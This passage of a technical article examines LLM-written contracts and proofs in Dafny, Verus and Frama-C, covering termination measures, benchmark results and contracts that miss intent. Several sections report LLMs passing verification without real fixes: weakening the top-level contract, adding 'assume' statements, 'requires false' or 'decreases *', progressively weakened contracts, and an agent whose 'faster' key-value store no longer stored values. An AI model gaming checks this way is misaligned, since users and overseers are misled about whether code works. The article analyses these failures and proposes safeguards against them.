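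Any claim follows from "false", so a verifier that accepts these contracts will also accept any claim about the code after a call to f. If f runs, the program hangs before it reaches that code. Lemmas are more dangerous. Dafny programmers write them much like functions, but the compiler removes them because they serve only the proof. If two lemmas were built like f and g, a call to one would prove "false", and the compiled program would still run the code after the call, which the verifier would have accepted no matter what it did.

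Dafny blocks this by requiring a termination measure, a value that goes down with every recursive call. *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny* (Leino, 2016) states the condition as a decrease in a well-founded order, which is an order without infinite descending chains, such as the usual order on the natural numbers. The programmer writes the measure in a "decreases" clause, or Dafny guesses one. Dafny checks functions that call each other as well as those that call themselves.

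No measure works for f and g. The call from f(n) to g(n) requires g(n) to have a smaller measure than f(n), and the call back requires the opposite. If each function instead passed on n − 1, the measure n would decrease until it reached 0. The function would then have to return without a further call, so the verifier would have to prove "false" without relying on the other function's contract, and the proof would fail. A measure thus forces the recursion to have a base case, which corresponds to step 1 in the induction on steps.

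A single number isn't always enough. In an example from Dafny's documentation, f takes a tree and passes its two branches, x and y, to g, which calls f on each branch. The step from f to g only takes the tree apart, so the size of the data stays the same. The solution is to use pairs and compare their first parts, looking at the second parts only if the first are equal. With B(x, y) as the tree made of x and y, the measures are:

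| Call | Measure before | Measure after | What goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(B(x, y)) calls g(x, y) | B(x, y), 1 | B(x, y), 0 | the second part |
| g(x, y) calls f(x) | B(x, y), 0 | x, 1 | the first part |

Dafny can often guess the measure when one function calls itself, but here the programmer has to supply it. Purdue University's *Proof Techniques in Dafny* points out that with a valid measure, the proof covers total correctness. A programmer can also mark a method "decreases *" to turn off its termination check. This is reasonable for a server that should run forever, but it is worth checking in LLM-written code, because it also allows a method with the postcondition "ensures false" to pass verification.

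### What a checker must establish

Before a circular argument counts, a checker has to establish the points below, and prose contracts need them as much as formal ones do.

1. **Where the circles are.** Verus, a verifier for Rust, treats functions as mutually recursive if each depends on all the others, directly or through further calls. The person or LLM that wrote one of the functions may not have seen the circle.
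2. **That the guarantees supply the assumptions.** Each module's assumption must follow from what the others guarantee and from what the whole program may assume.
3. **That the circle has a starting point.** At the first step, or in the base case of a recursion, each guarantee must hold without help from the circle.
4. **That every circle contains a delay.** Somewhere in it, a module must rely only on what the others did earlier, so that they can't all fail at the same step.
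5. **That the properties suit the induction.** Safety properties do. Eventual properties need McMillan's form, "at every time, p", and usually fairness constraints too.
6. **That recursive calls end.** A measure must go down in a well-founded order at every call around the circle. Its definition must not depend on the functions whose termination it is supposed to prove.

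## Having LLMs write and prove contracts across several modules

When an LLM does the writing, work on a program with several modules goes roughly like this:

1. Split the program into modules and decide which ones call which.
2. Write the top-level contract and a contract for each module.
3. Write the code, together with the hints the verifier needs, such as loop invariants and termination measures.
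4. Run the verifier on every module and every call.
5. Pass the error messages back to the LLM, let it change the code, the hints or the interior contracts, and return to step 4.

Most of what the LLM writes needs no trust, because a mistake makes a proof fail:

| What the LLM writes | What checks it | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Split into modules | Nothing directly | Proofs become harder or fail |
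| Top-level contract | Nothing, unless someone compares it with the intent | Wrong code can pass |
| Interior contracts | The verifier, in the module and in its callers | A proof fails |
| Code | The verifier | A proof fails |
| Invariants, measures and lemmas | The verifier | A proof fails |

During the repair step, an LLM can get rid of an error message without fixing anything, either by weakening the top-level contract or by adding an "assume" statement, which makes Dafny or Verus accept a claim without proof. Someone therefore has to settle the top-level contract before the repairs begin, and a separate program should check that the LLM has neither changed it nor added assumptions. The LLM can safely change interior contracts as long as the verifier rechecks the module and all its callers.

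### A test with the contracts removed

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can write contracts that fit together. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the functions into Dafny from Python solutions to programming puzzles. Xu and colleagues then removed all the contract clauses, including the frame conditions and termination measures, and had 13 LLMs restore them. A program counted as solved if Dafny verified the result.

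With up to eight attempts per program, the models wrote valid Dafny syntax 95.67% of the time on average, but only 3.69% of their programs passed verification. The 3.69% average looks too high, since the paper's listed results for the 13 models average about 1.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7%. On earlier single-function benchmarks, LLMs had passed about 58%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) revised the numbers in *Local Success Does Not Compose* for ICLR, a machine learning conference. In this version, the best model solves only 2% of the 300 chains in eight attempts, and most models solve less than 1%. They also added 100 programs in which calls can branch and merge, and these were similarly difficult.

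The models in the first version date from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what LLMs can do in late 2026. Xu and colleagues attributed the failures to a basic limitation of the architecture that LLMs share, but their experiment can't establish this, because other features of the test also lowered the scores.

One possible reason for the low scores is that the models worked without step 5, so they never saw Dafny's error messages. When Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs for the benchmark, it had up to ten rounds of repair using those messages, and it produced 564 verified programs from 1,200 attempts. When the same model took the test, it solved 3.33% in eight attempts. The two tasks differ, since the translator could also choose the Dafny code, but the gap suggests that much of the success comes from the repairs. The instructions may also have hurt. In the published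 prompt, Xu and colleagues told the models to keep the preconditions and postconditions exactly as given, although the programs no longer had any.

The drop from single functions to DafnyCOMP may also have as much to do with inventing contracts as with composing them. DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, keeps the contracts and removes the invariants and assertions, so a model has to prove a given contract, while in DafnyCOMP it has to invent one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later proved 86% of DafnyBench with better supporting software, according to *DafnyPro* (2026).

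A trivial contract could pass this test. If a model writes "requires false" above every function, Dafny checks each function only for inputs that satisfy "false", and there are none. Every call also passes, because the caller assumes "false" too. The whole program then verifies, although no one could legitimately call it. Writing "ensures true" everywhere is less reliable, because it fails as soon as a later call or assertion needs a fact about an earlier result. Xu and colleagues list "ensures true" among the trivial solutions to avoid, but their score depends only on whether Dafny verifies the program. The reported pass rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of programs with useful contracts. The pass rates are so low that the models evidently seldom passed with trivial contracts.

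### How one weak postcondition spreads

Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause. In the largest group, 39.2%, the contracts suited their own function but didn't fit the rest of the program. In 21.7%, the contracts or hints contradicted the code. One model, for example, inserted the assertion 0 ≥ 1 into otherwise reasonable code. In another 14.1%, an inductive argument failed, usually because a loop didn't preserve its invariant or a recursive function had no valid termination measure. The remaining quarter were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems.

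One of the failed inductions involved a greatest common divisor function in which gcd(a, b) calls gcd(b, a mod b). The model supplied no measure, so Dafny used its default, which compares the first arguments before the second. That default fails because the first argument can increase, as when gcd(12, 18) calls gcd(18, 12). The second argument always decreases if it starts out positive, so the function needed the measure b and the precondition b ≥ 0.

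The largest group includes what Xu and colleagues call a domino effect. Their example is a function that adds up the digits of a number, with correct code but without the postcondition that the sum is at least 0. Here is a small program built around such a function:

```
digitSum(n) returns s
  requires n ≥ 0
  ensures  s ≥ 0

double(s) returns t
  ensures  t = 2 × s

root(t) returns u
  requires t ≥ 0
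  ensures  u × u ≤ t < (u + 1) × (u + 1)
```

The program computes root(double(digitSum(n))). For n = 38, the digit sum is 11, its double is 22, and the square root of 22, rounded down, is 4.

Now suppose the LLM leaves "s ≥ 0" out of digitSum's contract. The code of digitSum still passes, because a weaker guarantee is easier to prove, and double passes too. At the call to root, the verifier has to prove t ≥ 0 from t = 2 × s alone. The solver finds the counterexample s = −1, t = −2, so the verifier rejects the program. digitSum never returns −1, but its contract now allows it to. If the program then passed s or t to ten more functions that need a non-negative number, the verifier couldn't prove any of those preconditions from the contracts.

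The error message points to the call to root, two functions away from the missing clause. An LLM that repairs only the place named in the message might add "requires s ≥ 0" to double. That moves the error one call earlier, because the verifier must now prove s ≥ 0 before the call to double. The missing clause belongs in digitSum, which also needs a loop invariant stating that the running total is never negative.

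Even "s ≥ 0" can be too weak. In two of the failures that Xu and colleagues print, the model included this clause, but Dafny could not prove the precondition of a later call in one program, and in the other it could not prove an assertion that a later value was at least 1. Suppose the next function divides by s, so it requires s ≥ 1. This holds whenever n ≥ 1, so digitSum could guarantee "if n ≥ 1, then s ≥ 1". But the old invariant is too weak to prove that. The loop repeatedly removes the last digit of a number and adds it to the total, so the invariant has to be something like "if n ≥ 1, then either some of the number is left or the total is at least 1". This holds because the number can reach 0 only when the loop removes a nonzero digit. A stronger precondition on one function can therefore require a new contract and a new proof for a function earlier in the chain.

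### Proving contracts that already exist

LLMs do far better when someone else supplies the contracts. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 849 functions and lemmas from eight open-source Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Experts had already verified these systems with Verus. In each task, the LLM gets one of these functions or lemmas without its proof, plus its contract and the contracts of everything it depends on. Verus assumes the dependencies' contracts hold and checks only the new proof. The tasks are large, averaging 498 lines of specification, and the experts' proofs averaged 54 lines.

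Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 94% of the tasks. It ran in an ordinary coding agent that could call Verus repeatedly, and it took about 15 minutes and $14 per task. GPT-5 proved 50% in the same kind of agent, and o4-mini, which was also tested in DafnyCOMP, proved 17%. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from an operating system whose code was not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memorised proofs can't explain its result. The models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

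Yang and colleagues guarded against false repairs by giving the agents a program that checks whether they have modified the task. They also built a more elaborate agent that planned each proof and passed the work to more than 16 specialised agents. Using it raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. The elaborate agent stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes, while the ordinary one could decide when to stop.

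In 460 of the tasks, the experts had used helper lemmas, which are smaller claims proved separately. The standard version of the benchmark gives the LLM the statements of these lemmas but not the proofs. When Yang and colleagues removed the statements as well, Opus 4.5 fell from 92% to 87% on these tasks and Sonnet 4.5 from 71% to 57%. On the hardest project, a controller for the Kubernetes system, Opus 4.5 proved only 41%, at $96 per task. Inventing a lemma is similar to inventing an interior contract, because the verifier checks it and the user never relies on it directly. Opus 4.5 could usually invent the lemmas it needed, but not when the specification ran to about two thousand lines, as it did in the Kubernetes tasks.

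In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied LLM-written proofs to software that had not been designed for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes.

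According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that, within a model of the machine, no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proven property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library.

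The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No one has to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks every step. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

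Claude didn't have to work out what these libraries are for, because "does not crash" means the same for every program and the rest of each specification came from an existing test. In another experiment, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. That contract is specific to the program, but it also came from outside the code.

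In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the results above are consistent with it. LLMs scored low in a test where they had to invent contracts and high in projects that supplied them. But the LLMs in those projects were also newer and could learn from error messages, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to the contracts.

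### Finding contracts with counterexamples

Counterexamples can help an LLM invent a contract by showing where a proposal is wrong. PolyVer, the tool for programs that mix C and Rust, keeps two sets of examples for each function. Each example is a pair of states, one before the call and one after.

- A positive example is something the function really can do. The verifier supplies one when a proposed contract forbids it, and the next contract has to allow it.
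- A negative example is something the function can't do although its contract allows it. The next contract has to exclude it.

PolyVer gets its negative examples from runs in which the model checker finds a violation of the whole program's property. For each call in such a run, PolyVer uses the verifier to try to prove that the function, started in the state before the call, never ends in the state after it. If the proof succeeds, that pair of states becomes a negative example. If every call in the run is possible, the run is real and the program violates the property.

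In the subway program, granting request 1 became a positive example, and the jump from 2 to 10 became a negative one. The property was that the train passes within 12 minutes. It is false because the controller can refuse the first three requests. Each refusal adds two minutes and passing takes ten, so the train may need 16 minutes.

The procedure may never finish, because the LLM is not guaranteed to find a suitable contract. In a satellite program with 424 lines of C, the LLM had trouble with the routine that steers the satellite. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comment explaining the routine's logic helped greatly.

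PolyVer also needs a verifier for each language. C++ has no well-established verifier that handles whole programs, so Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, used a fuzzer to produce the counterexamples. In their system, Spec-Agent, an LLM reads a function and its documentation and proposes a contract. Spec-Agent turns the contract into a check that runs along with the function, and the fuzzer tries large numbers of inputs. If an input violates the contract, the LLM gets that input and proposes another contract.

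C++ functions often use pointers, and two pointers may refer to the same memory cell. Spec-Agent can therefore write contracts in separation logic, which has notation for whether they do. "x ↦ 1" means that the cell at x contains 1, and "x ↦ 1 ⋆ y ↦ 2" means that the cell at x contains 1, the cell at y contains 2, and the two cells are different. Spec-Agent chooses one of four logics for each function, depending on whether the function contains loops or uses dynamically allocated memory, and rejects contracts that don't use the chosen logic.

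Suresh and colleagues tried it on 1,159 documented functions from two large C++ projects. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model, 85.87% of the functions in one project and 77.73% in the other received a contract that passed every test. Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary coding agent reached 81.48% and 66.69%, at about ten times the token cost. Two experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen contracts from each project, and Suresh and colleagues report no false ones.

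Passing every test is easy for a contract that requires nothing. Of the contracts that passed with Qwen3-Coder-Next, 5.84% in the first project and 16.94% in the second amounted to "true". Others can be just as empty without looking it. Suresh and colleagues suggest encoding "if p then q1 else q2" as

(p implies q1) or (not p implies q2).

This formula is always true, whatever q1 and q2 are, because the first implication holds when p is false and the second holds when p is true. A contract in this form would allow the function to return anything, so no fuzzer could find a counterexample. The "or" should be an "and".

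Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the fuzzer can show that a contract is wrong but not that it is right. This matters when someone composes the contracts, because a verifier could prove a caller correct by assuming a contract that only a fuzzer has checked. If that contract is false for some untested input, the proof will still succeed, and the program can fail on that input.

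## How proved code can still miss what was asked

A proof shows that a module meets its contract, but the contract itself can depart from the intent in several ways. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that takes $10 off orders of $100 or more. An LLM writes this function, where t is the order total in dollars:

```
discount(t) returns r
{ if t > 100 then r := t - 10 else r := t }
```

An order of exactly $100 should cost $90, but the function returns 100. Here are seven contracts that an LLM might write for it:

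```
matching      ensures  if t ≥ 100 then r = t - 10 else r = t

absent        (no ensures clause)

vacuous       ensures  r ≤ t or r > t

too weak      ensures  r ≤ t

misled        ensures  if t > 100 then r = t - 10 else r = t

wrong         ensures  if t ≥ 100 then r = 0.9 × t else r = t

too strong    requires t > 100
              ensures  r = t - 10
```

The verifier's verdict depends on which of them it gets:

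| Contract | Verdict on the buggy code | Verdict on correct code | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Rejects | Accepts | Nobody |
| Absent, vacuous or too weak | Accepts | Accepts | The user, or a caller that needs a stronger guarantee |
| Misled | Accepts | Rejects | The user, or a caller that needs the right price |
| Wrong | Rejects | Rejects | The programmer, and the user if someone changes the code to fit |
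| Too strong a precondition | Accepts | Accepts | A caller with a smaller order, or the user |

Even the matching contract can miss part of the intent. If the owner doesn't want discounts on gift cards but never said so, the contract omits this requirement. The verifier then accepts code that discounts gift cards, and the owner loses money.

The effect of an error in a contract depends on where the contract sits in the program. If `discount` is an interior module, the proof of any caller that needs more than "r ≤ t" fails, which exposes the error. If `discount` is the whole program, the error reaches the user because no other proof depends on the contract. The same is true of preconditions. A verified caller must prove t > 100, which it can't do for a $50 order. At the top level, that order may come straight from a customer, and the proof then guarantees nothing about it.

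The opposite errors cause false alarms. Adding "r < t" to the matching postcondition would make it too strong, and the verifier would reject correct code because small orders keep their price. A missing precondition has a similar effect. In an example from *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), GPT-5 wrote a contract for a function that computes angles but did not exclude meaningless inputs. A checker then reported a failure for (−1, −1, −1), even though the reference solution behaves the same way on that input. The code did have a real bug, which showed up at (12, 0, 0).

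An LLM's contract is therefore good enough if it refines the intended one. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores contracts this way, requiring that the intended precondition imply the LLM's precondition and that the LLM's postcondition imply the intended one. If the implication between preconditions ran the other way, an LLM could earn credit for excluding difficult inputs, which would also make the proof easier.

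### Missing and empty contracts

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) counted how often programs that pass verification have no postcondition. They rebuilt an earlier pipeline in which an LLM writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and the compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the HumanEval benchmark's 164 small problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Dafny still proves that a program without a postcondition terminates and doesn't read past the end of a list, but not that its result is right.

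These figures probably reflect the prompt more than the model. Vempaty and colleagues copied the prompt from the earlier work, and its example has no postcondition. Instead, it has a series of "expect" statements that check the program's output on particular inputs. Dafny's verifier assumes these statements are true, and the compiled program checks them when it runs, so they are tests. The model followed this example. The 1.9% is also a strict count, because a postcondition such as r = 2 × x can be exactly right without referring to a separate specification.

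Most of the code also worked, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's standard tests. Those tests are the main evidence that it worked, and Dafny's 99.1% adds little.

Vempaty and colleagues also assessed VCG, a pipeline they built that rejects any proof whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. According to *VCG*, Emergence AI's own account of the pipeline, an audit had found that about 27% of the components Dafny accepted lacked such a reference. Even with this check, 11.48% of 1,080 fully proved programs on one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.82% of 1,545 on another.

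A specification doesn't help if it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of at least 0, the verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. They did not establish how many of the failures came from bad contracts. The translation into Rust, the software that runs the tests or the tests themselves could also have caused failures.

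Passing the hidden tests doesn't show that a contract is good, either. On the second benchmark, 1,316 proved programs passed them, but only 40.7% also passed a stricter set of checks, which includes running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues have an interest in making their own system look better than the older pipeline, but these results count against their system.

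Proving code against a flawed contract may make the code worse. Emergence AI found that VCG's Python programs passed benchmark tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than code the same model wrote directly. The company attributes this partly to contracts that misstated the request. It also suspects that many of the problems were in the model's training data, which would help the model more when it writes code directly.

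### Weak guarantees and narrow assumptions

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in contracts written for existing Java methods. They ran six LLMs with several prompts, along with two older tools, and collected 14,936 contracts that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the output was the original method with no contract, so the verifier had nothing to check the code against.

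One of the LLM-written contracts was both too weak and too strong. The method swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character unchanged. The contract was roughly:

```
requires 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
ensures  if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z' then 'A' ≤ r ≤ 'Z'
```

The postcondition allows any capital letter for a lowercase input and any result for other inputs, so a method that always returned "A" would satisfy it. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the real method handles correctly. Fixing the contract requires strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition, but the verifier accepts the contract as written and so reports neither problem.

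A precondition can be so strong that it makes the contract vacuous. Houdini, one of the older tools, starts with many candidate clauses and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, because it assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so contradictory ones stay in the contract. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the comparison, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks. But in 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

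To measure how much the contracts covered, Misu and colleagues checked them against correct outputs and slightly altered ones. Of the contracts the verifier accepted, only 35.6% allowed at least three quarters of the correct outputs and ruled out at least three quarters of the altered ones. Most of the LLMs in this comparison are old, so current models may well do better, but the verifier would still accept bad contracts as well as good ones.

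A missing clause also affects the code an LLM writes. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) removed or loosened a postcondition in each of 16 Verus tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5 write three implementations per task. Of the 48 implementations, 42 met the weakened contract, but only 14 still passed verification once Agrawal restored the original postcondition. When the model had the full contract from the start, it succeeded 44 times. The tasks were therefore well within its ability, and the weak contract accounts for most of the failures. The test was severe, though, because in many tasks the change removed every requirement on the output.

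### Contracts that copy the bug

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that specifications extracted from code can inherit the code's bugs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens.

They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 were faulty. An LLM received the problem statement and the program, with no warning that the program might be faulty, and wrote a contract for Frama-C to check. For a faulty program, a faithful contract should make the proof fail. GPT-5.5 had these results on the 903 faulty programs:

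| Contract | Proof | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Fails | 235 |
| Wrong | Fails | 156 |
| Unclassified | Fails | 303 |
| Misled | Succeeds | 27 |
| Weak | Succeeds | 6 |
| Not well-formed | None | 176 |

Of the 727 well-formed contracts, 33 led to a false acceptance. Only 26% of the faulty programs got a contract classed as faithful. The two smaller or cheaper models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, produced 83 and 69 false acceptances from fewer well-formed contracts.

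With GPT-5.5's contracts, the verifier accepted 33 of the 903 faulty programs and only 126 of the 500 correct ones. About one in five of the programs it accepted was therefore faulty (33 of 159). This share depends on the mix of programs, and nearly two thirds of those in the benchmark were faulty.

Wang and colleagues used test runs to sort the contracts. Frama-C can turn a contract into checks that run along with a program. They ran each faulty program with these checks on up to 40 contest tests, choosing tests that the program fails where possible. They then applied these rules:

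- If the proof failed, the contract counted as faithful if it accepted fewer than 60% of the runs with a wrong output. Otherwise it counted as wrong.
- If the proof succeeded, the contract counted as weak if it accepted at least 60% of the runs with a wrong output and rejected at most 10% of those with a right one. Otherwise it counted as misled.
- If too few tests could run, or too many ran out of time, the contract remained unclassified.

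The rule for faithful contracts is lenient because it ignores how many correct outputs a contract rejects, so even "ensures false", which rejects every output, could count as faithful. But the method also misses faithful contracts. In a sample of 50 of GPT-5.5's contracts, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the rules classified 7 as faithful and left 13 unclassified. The 26% could therefore be too high or too low.

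Agreement between the rules and the human judges was moderate. For GPT-5.5, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.51, or 0.67 without the unclassified contracts. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using the human judgements, so agreement on new contracts might be lower. Both methods found 19 misled and 6 weak contracts in the sample. Still, the split between misled and weak is less certain than the total of 33. If the verifier has proved that a program meets a contract, the program's runs shouldn't violate it, except on inputs that the precondition excludes. A contract that copied the bug exactly would accept all the runs, so the rules would class it as weak.

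Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so GPT-5.5 could probably have written better contracts. They also gave Frama-C only 30 seconds and counted a timeout as a failed proof, so a timeout on a faulty program looks like a caught bug.

Frama-C accepted none of the 307 faulty programs with nested loops, but it also accepted only 5 of the 172 correct ones. Among programs without branches or loops, which are much easier to prove, it accepted 9 of 72 faulty programs and 31 of 48 correct ones. Better proof tools could therefore accept more faulty programs, especially complicated ones, unless the contracts also improve.

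### How repair pulls a contract towards the code

Faulty code can't be proved against a faithful contract, so an LLM that revises only the contract until the verifier accepts the code can only end with an unfaithful one. In the discount example, the verifier reports the counterexample t = 100, r = 100. The LLM can eliminate it by changing ≥ to >, which copies the bug into the contract, by loosening the postcondition to r ≤ t, or by adding the precondition t ≠ 100. Each edit produces a valid proof, but the customer with the $100 order still pays too much.

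Copying the code into the contract makes proofs easier, even when the code is correct. Wang and colleagues found that Frama-C accepted 183 of the 500 correct programs when GPT-5.5 wrote the contract from the code alone, but only 126 when GPT-5.5 also had the problem statement. In one problem, a shape grows step by step, and the task is to find the number of cells after n steps. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the contract, and the proof was immediate. With the problem statement, it wrote a step-by-step definition, which was closer to the request but required a proof by induction that the solver couldn't find. Choosing a method by its proof rate therefore tends to favour one that ignores the request.

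Wang and colleagues then tried a more careful method. The LLM first worked out preconditions and postconditions from the problem statement alone, then wrote the full contract and revised it in up to three rounds. A second LLM acted as a judge and could stop the revisions even if the proof had failed. For the 903 faulty programs, the results before and after repair were:

| Model | Well-formed before | Well-formed after | Faithful before | Faithful after |
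|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 846 | 256 | 251 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 492 | 676 | 220 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 476 | 683 | 204 | 257 |

Repair increased GPT-5.5's well-formed contracts by 119 but did not increase its faithful ones. Its number of faithful contracts peaked after the first round and then fell from 256 to 251, a drop that could be chance. The other two models gained faithful contracts, but for all three models, the share of well-formed contracts that were faithful fell after repair. On correct programs, where the code and the request agree, repair raised GPT-5.5's successful proofs from 110 to 166.

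Letting the LLM revise the code as well gives it an honest way out, but it may not take it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, had GPT-5.4 write both the code and the contract from a request, and describe how contracts can be "progressively weakened" until they no longer match the intended behaviour. They checked whether each proved contract still contained something specific to the request. Over their three benchmarks, with 435 tasks in total, the results add up as follows:

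| Method | Proved programs | Contract kept part of the request |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 65 | 53 (82%) |
| Written in stages and repaired, generic instructions | 183 | 103 (56%) |
| Written in stages and repaired, detailed instructions | 298 | 247 (83%) |

Repair with generic instructions nearly tripled the number of proofs, but many of the new contracts contained little more than safety conditions, such as valid memory access. Repair can help without weakening the contracts when detailed instructions explain how to write code that is easy to prove and how to keep the request in the contract. However, the test was lenient, since a contract passed if it covered even one branch of the request.

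Qian and colleagues avoid the erosion by keeping the contract fixed while the LLM repairs the code. But any mistakes in the contract then remain, and the LLM may change correct code to fit them.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A contract can match every word of a request and still permit code the user would reject. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program generated them again when needed.

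A proof of the written requirements would not have caught this, because none of them required the store to keep whatever values its users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to write that requirement down.

They list four ways in which written requirements come to differ from intent. The discount program could suffer from all of them:

- **Omission:** The owner never mentions gift cards.
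- **Ambiguity:** "Orders of $100 or more" could mean before or after tax.
- **Conflict:** Another rule forbids selling any product below cost, and the owner hasn't decided which rule takes priority.
- **Change:** The owner raises the limit to $150, but the contract still has the old one.

More proof effort doesn't help with any of these. Krentsel and colleagues argue that for most software nobody can certify that the written requirements are complete. People often recognise what they want only when they see the program do something else, and their wishes change. The exceptions are narrow tasks such as an 8-bit adder, which must return (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. A contract can state this exactly, but that contract does not cover the adder's speed or power consumption, which would need their own requirements.

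*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point about lean-zip, a data compression program. Its developers proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. Lorica notes that a program with this guarantee could still be slow or have security flaws. The guarantee would even hold for a program that returned its input unchanged and so compressed nothing.

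## Checking a formal contract against the request

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an LLM writing a proof gets a definite answer from the prover, while an LLM writing a contract has no definite check against the request. The five partial checks below are listed roughly from least to most effort. The last column refers to the faulty contracts for `discount`, which should take $10 off orders of $100 or more but leaves out orders of exactly $100.

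| Check | What it needs | Which `discount` contracts it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the contract is empty | The contract | Absent, vacuous |
| Try known examples | Inputs and outputs that someone vouches for | All, if the right examples are included |
| Alter the code | Many runs of the verifier | Absent, vacuous, too weak, too strong a precondition |
| Write a second contract | An LLM and a solver | All, unless the second contract has the same mistake |
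| Ask the person | The person's attention | All, and sometimes unstated wishes too |

The top-level contract needs these checks most, because a bad interior contract usually makes a proof fail.

### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

Researchers grade an LLM's contract by comparing it with the intended one. Let P and Q be the intended precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the LLM's. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, call a contract sound if only correct programs meet it and complete if all correct programs do. They define this separately for each half, for all inputs and outputs:

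- P′ is sound if P implies P′.
- P′ is complete if P′ implies P.
- Q′ is sound if P and Q′ together imply Q.
- Q′ is complete if P and Q together imply Q′.

A sound precondition admits every valid input, so the code must handle the difficult ones too. If the postcondition is also sound, the contract refines the intended contract.

*Beyond Postconditions*, which calls the task of writing such contracts NL2Contract, uses the same words the other way round. It starts from a function f that gives the right output for every valid input. A contract is sound if:

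1. every input that satisfies P′ is valid, and
2. for every such input, the output of f satisfies Q′.

A contract is sound if every violation of it reveals a real bug. It is complete if every program that differs from the intended function f on some valid input violates the contract on some input, so that no bug is missed. VERINA and NL2Contract use the two terms the other way round from each other, so their percentages of "sound" contracts measure different properties.

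Both definitions need the intended contract or a correct program, which benchmarks have and most users don't.

### Proving that a contract is empty

The easiest check is to have the verifier try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the contract is vacuous. The postcondition "r ≤ t or r > t" fails this check, and so does a conditional written with "or" where it needed "and". The check needs no examples and usually takes seconds.

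*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses both checks as Verus proofs. The proof about the postcondition leaves out the precondition, because a false precondition would make every postcondition look empty. The paper applies these and other checks to 13,716 files that five LLMs wrote for 762 tasks using four workflows. Verus accepted about half of the files, and only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files that could be evaluated had an empty contract.

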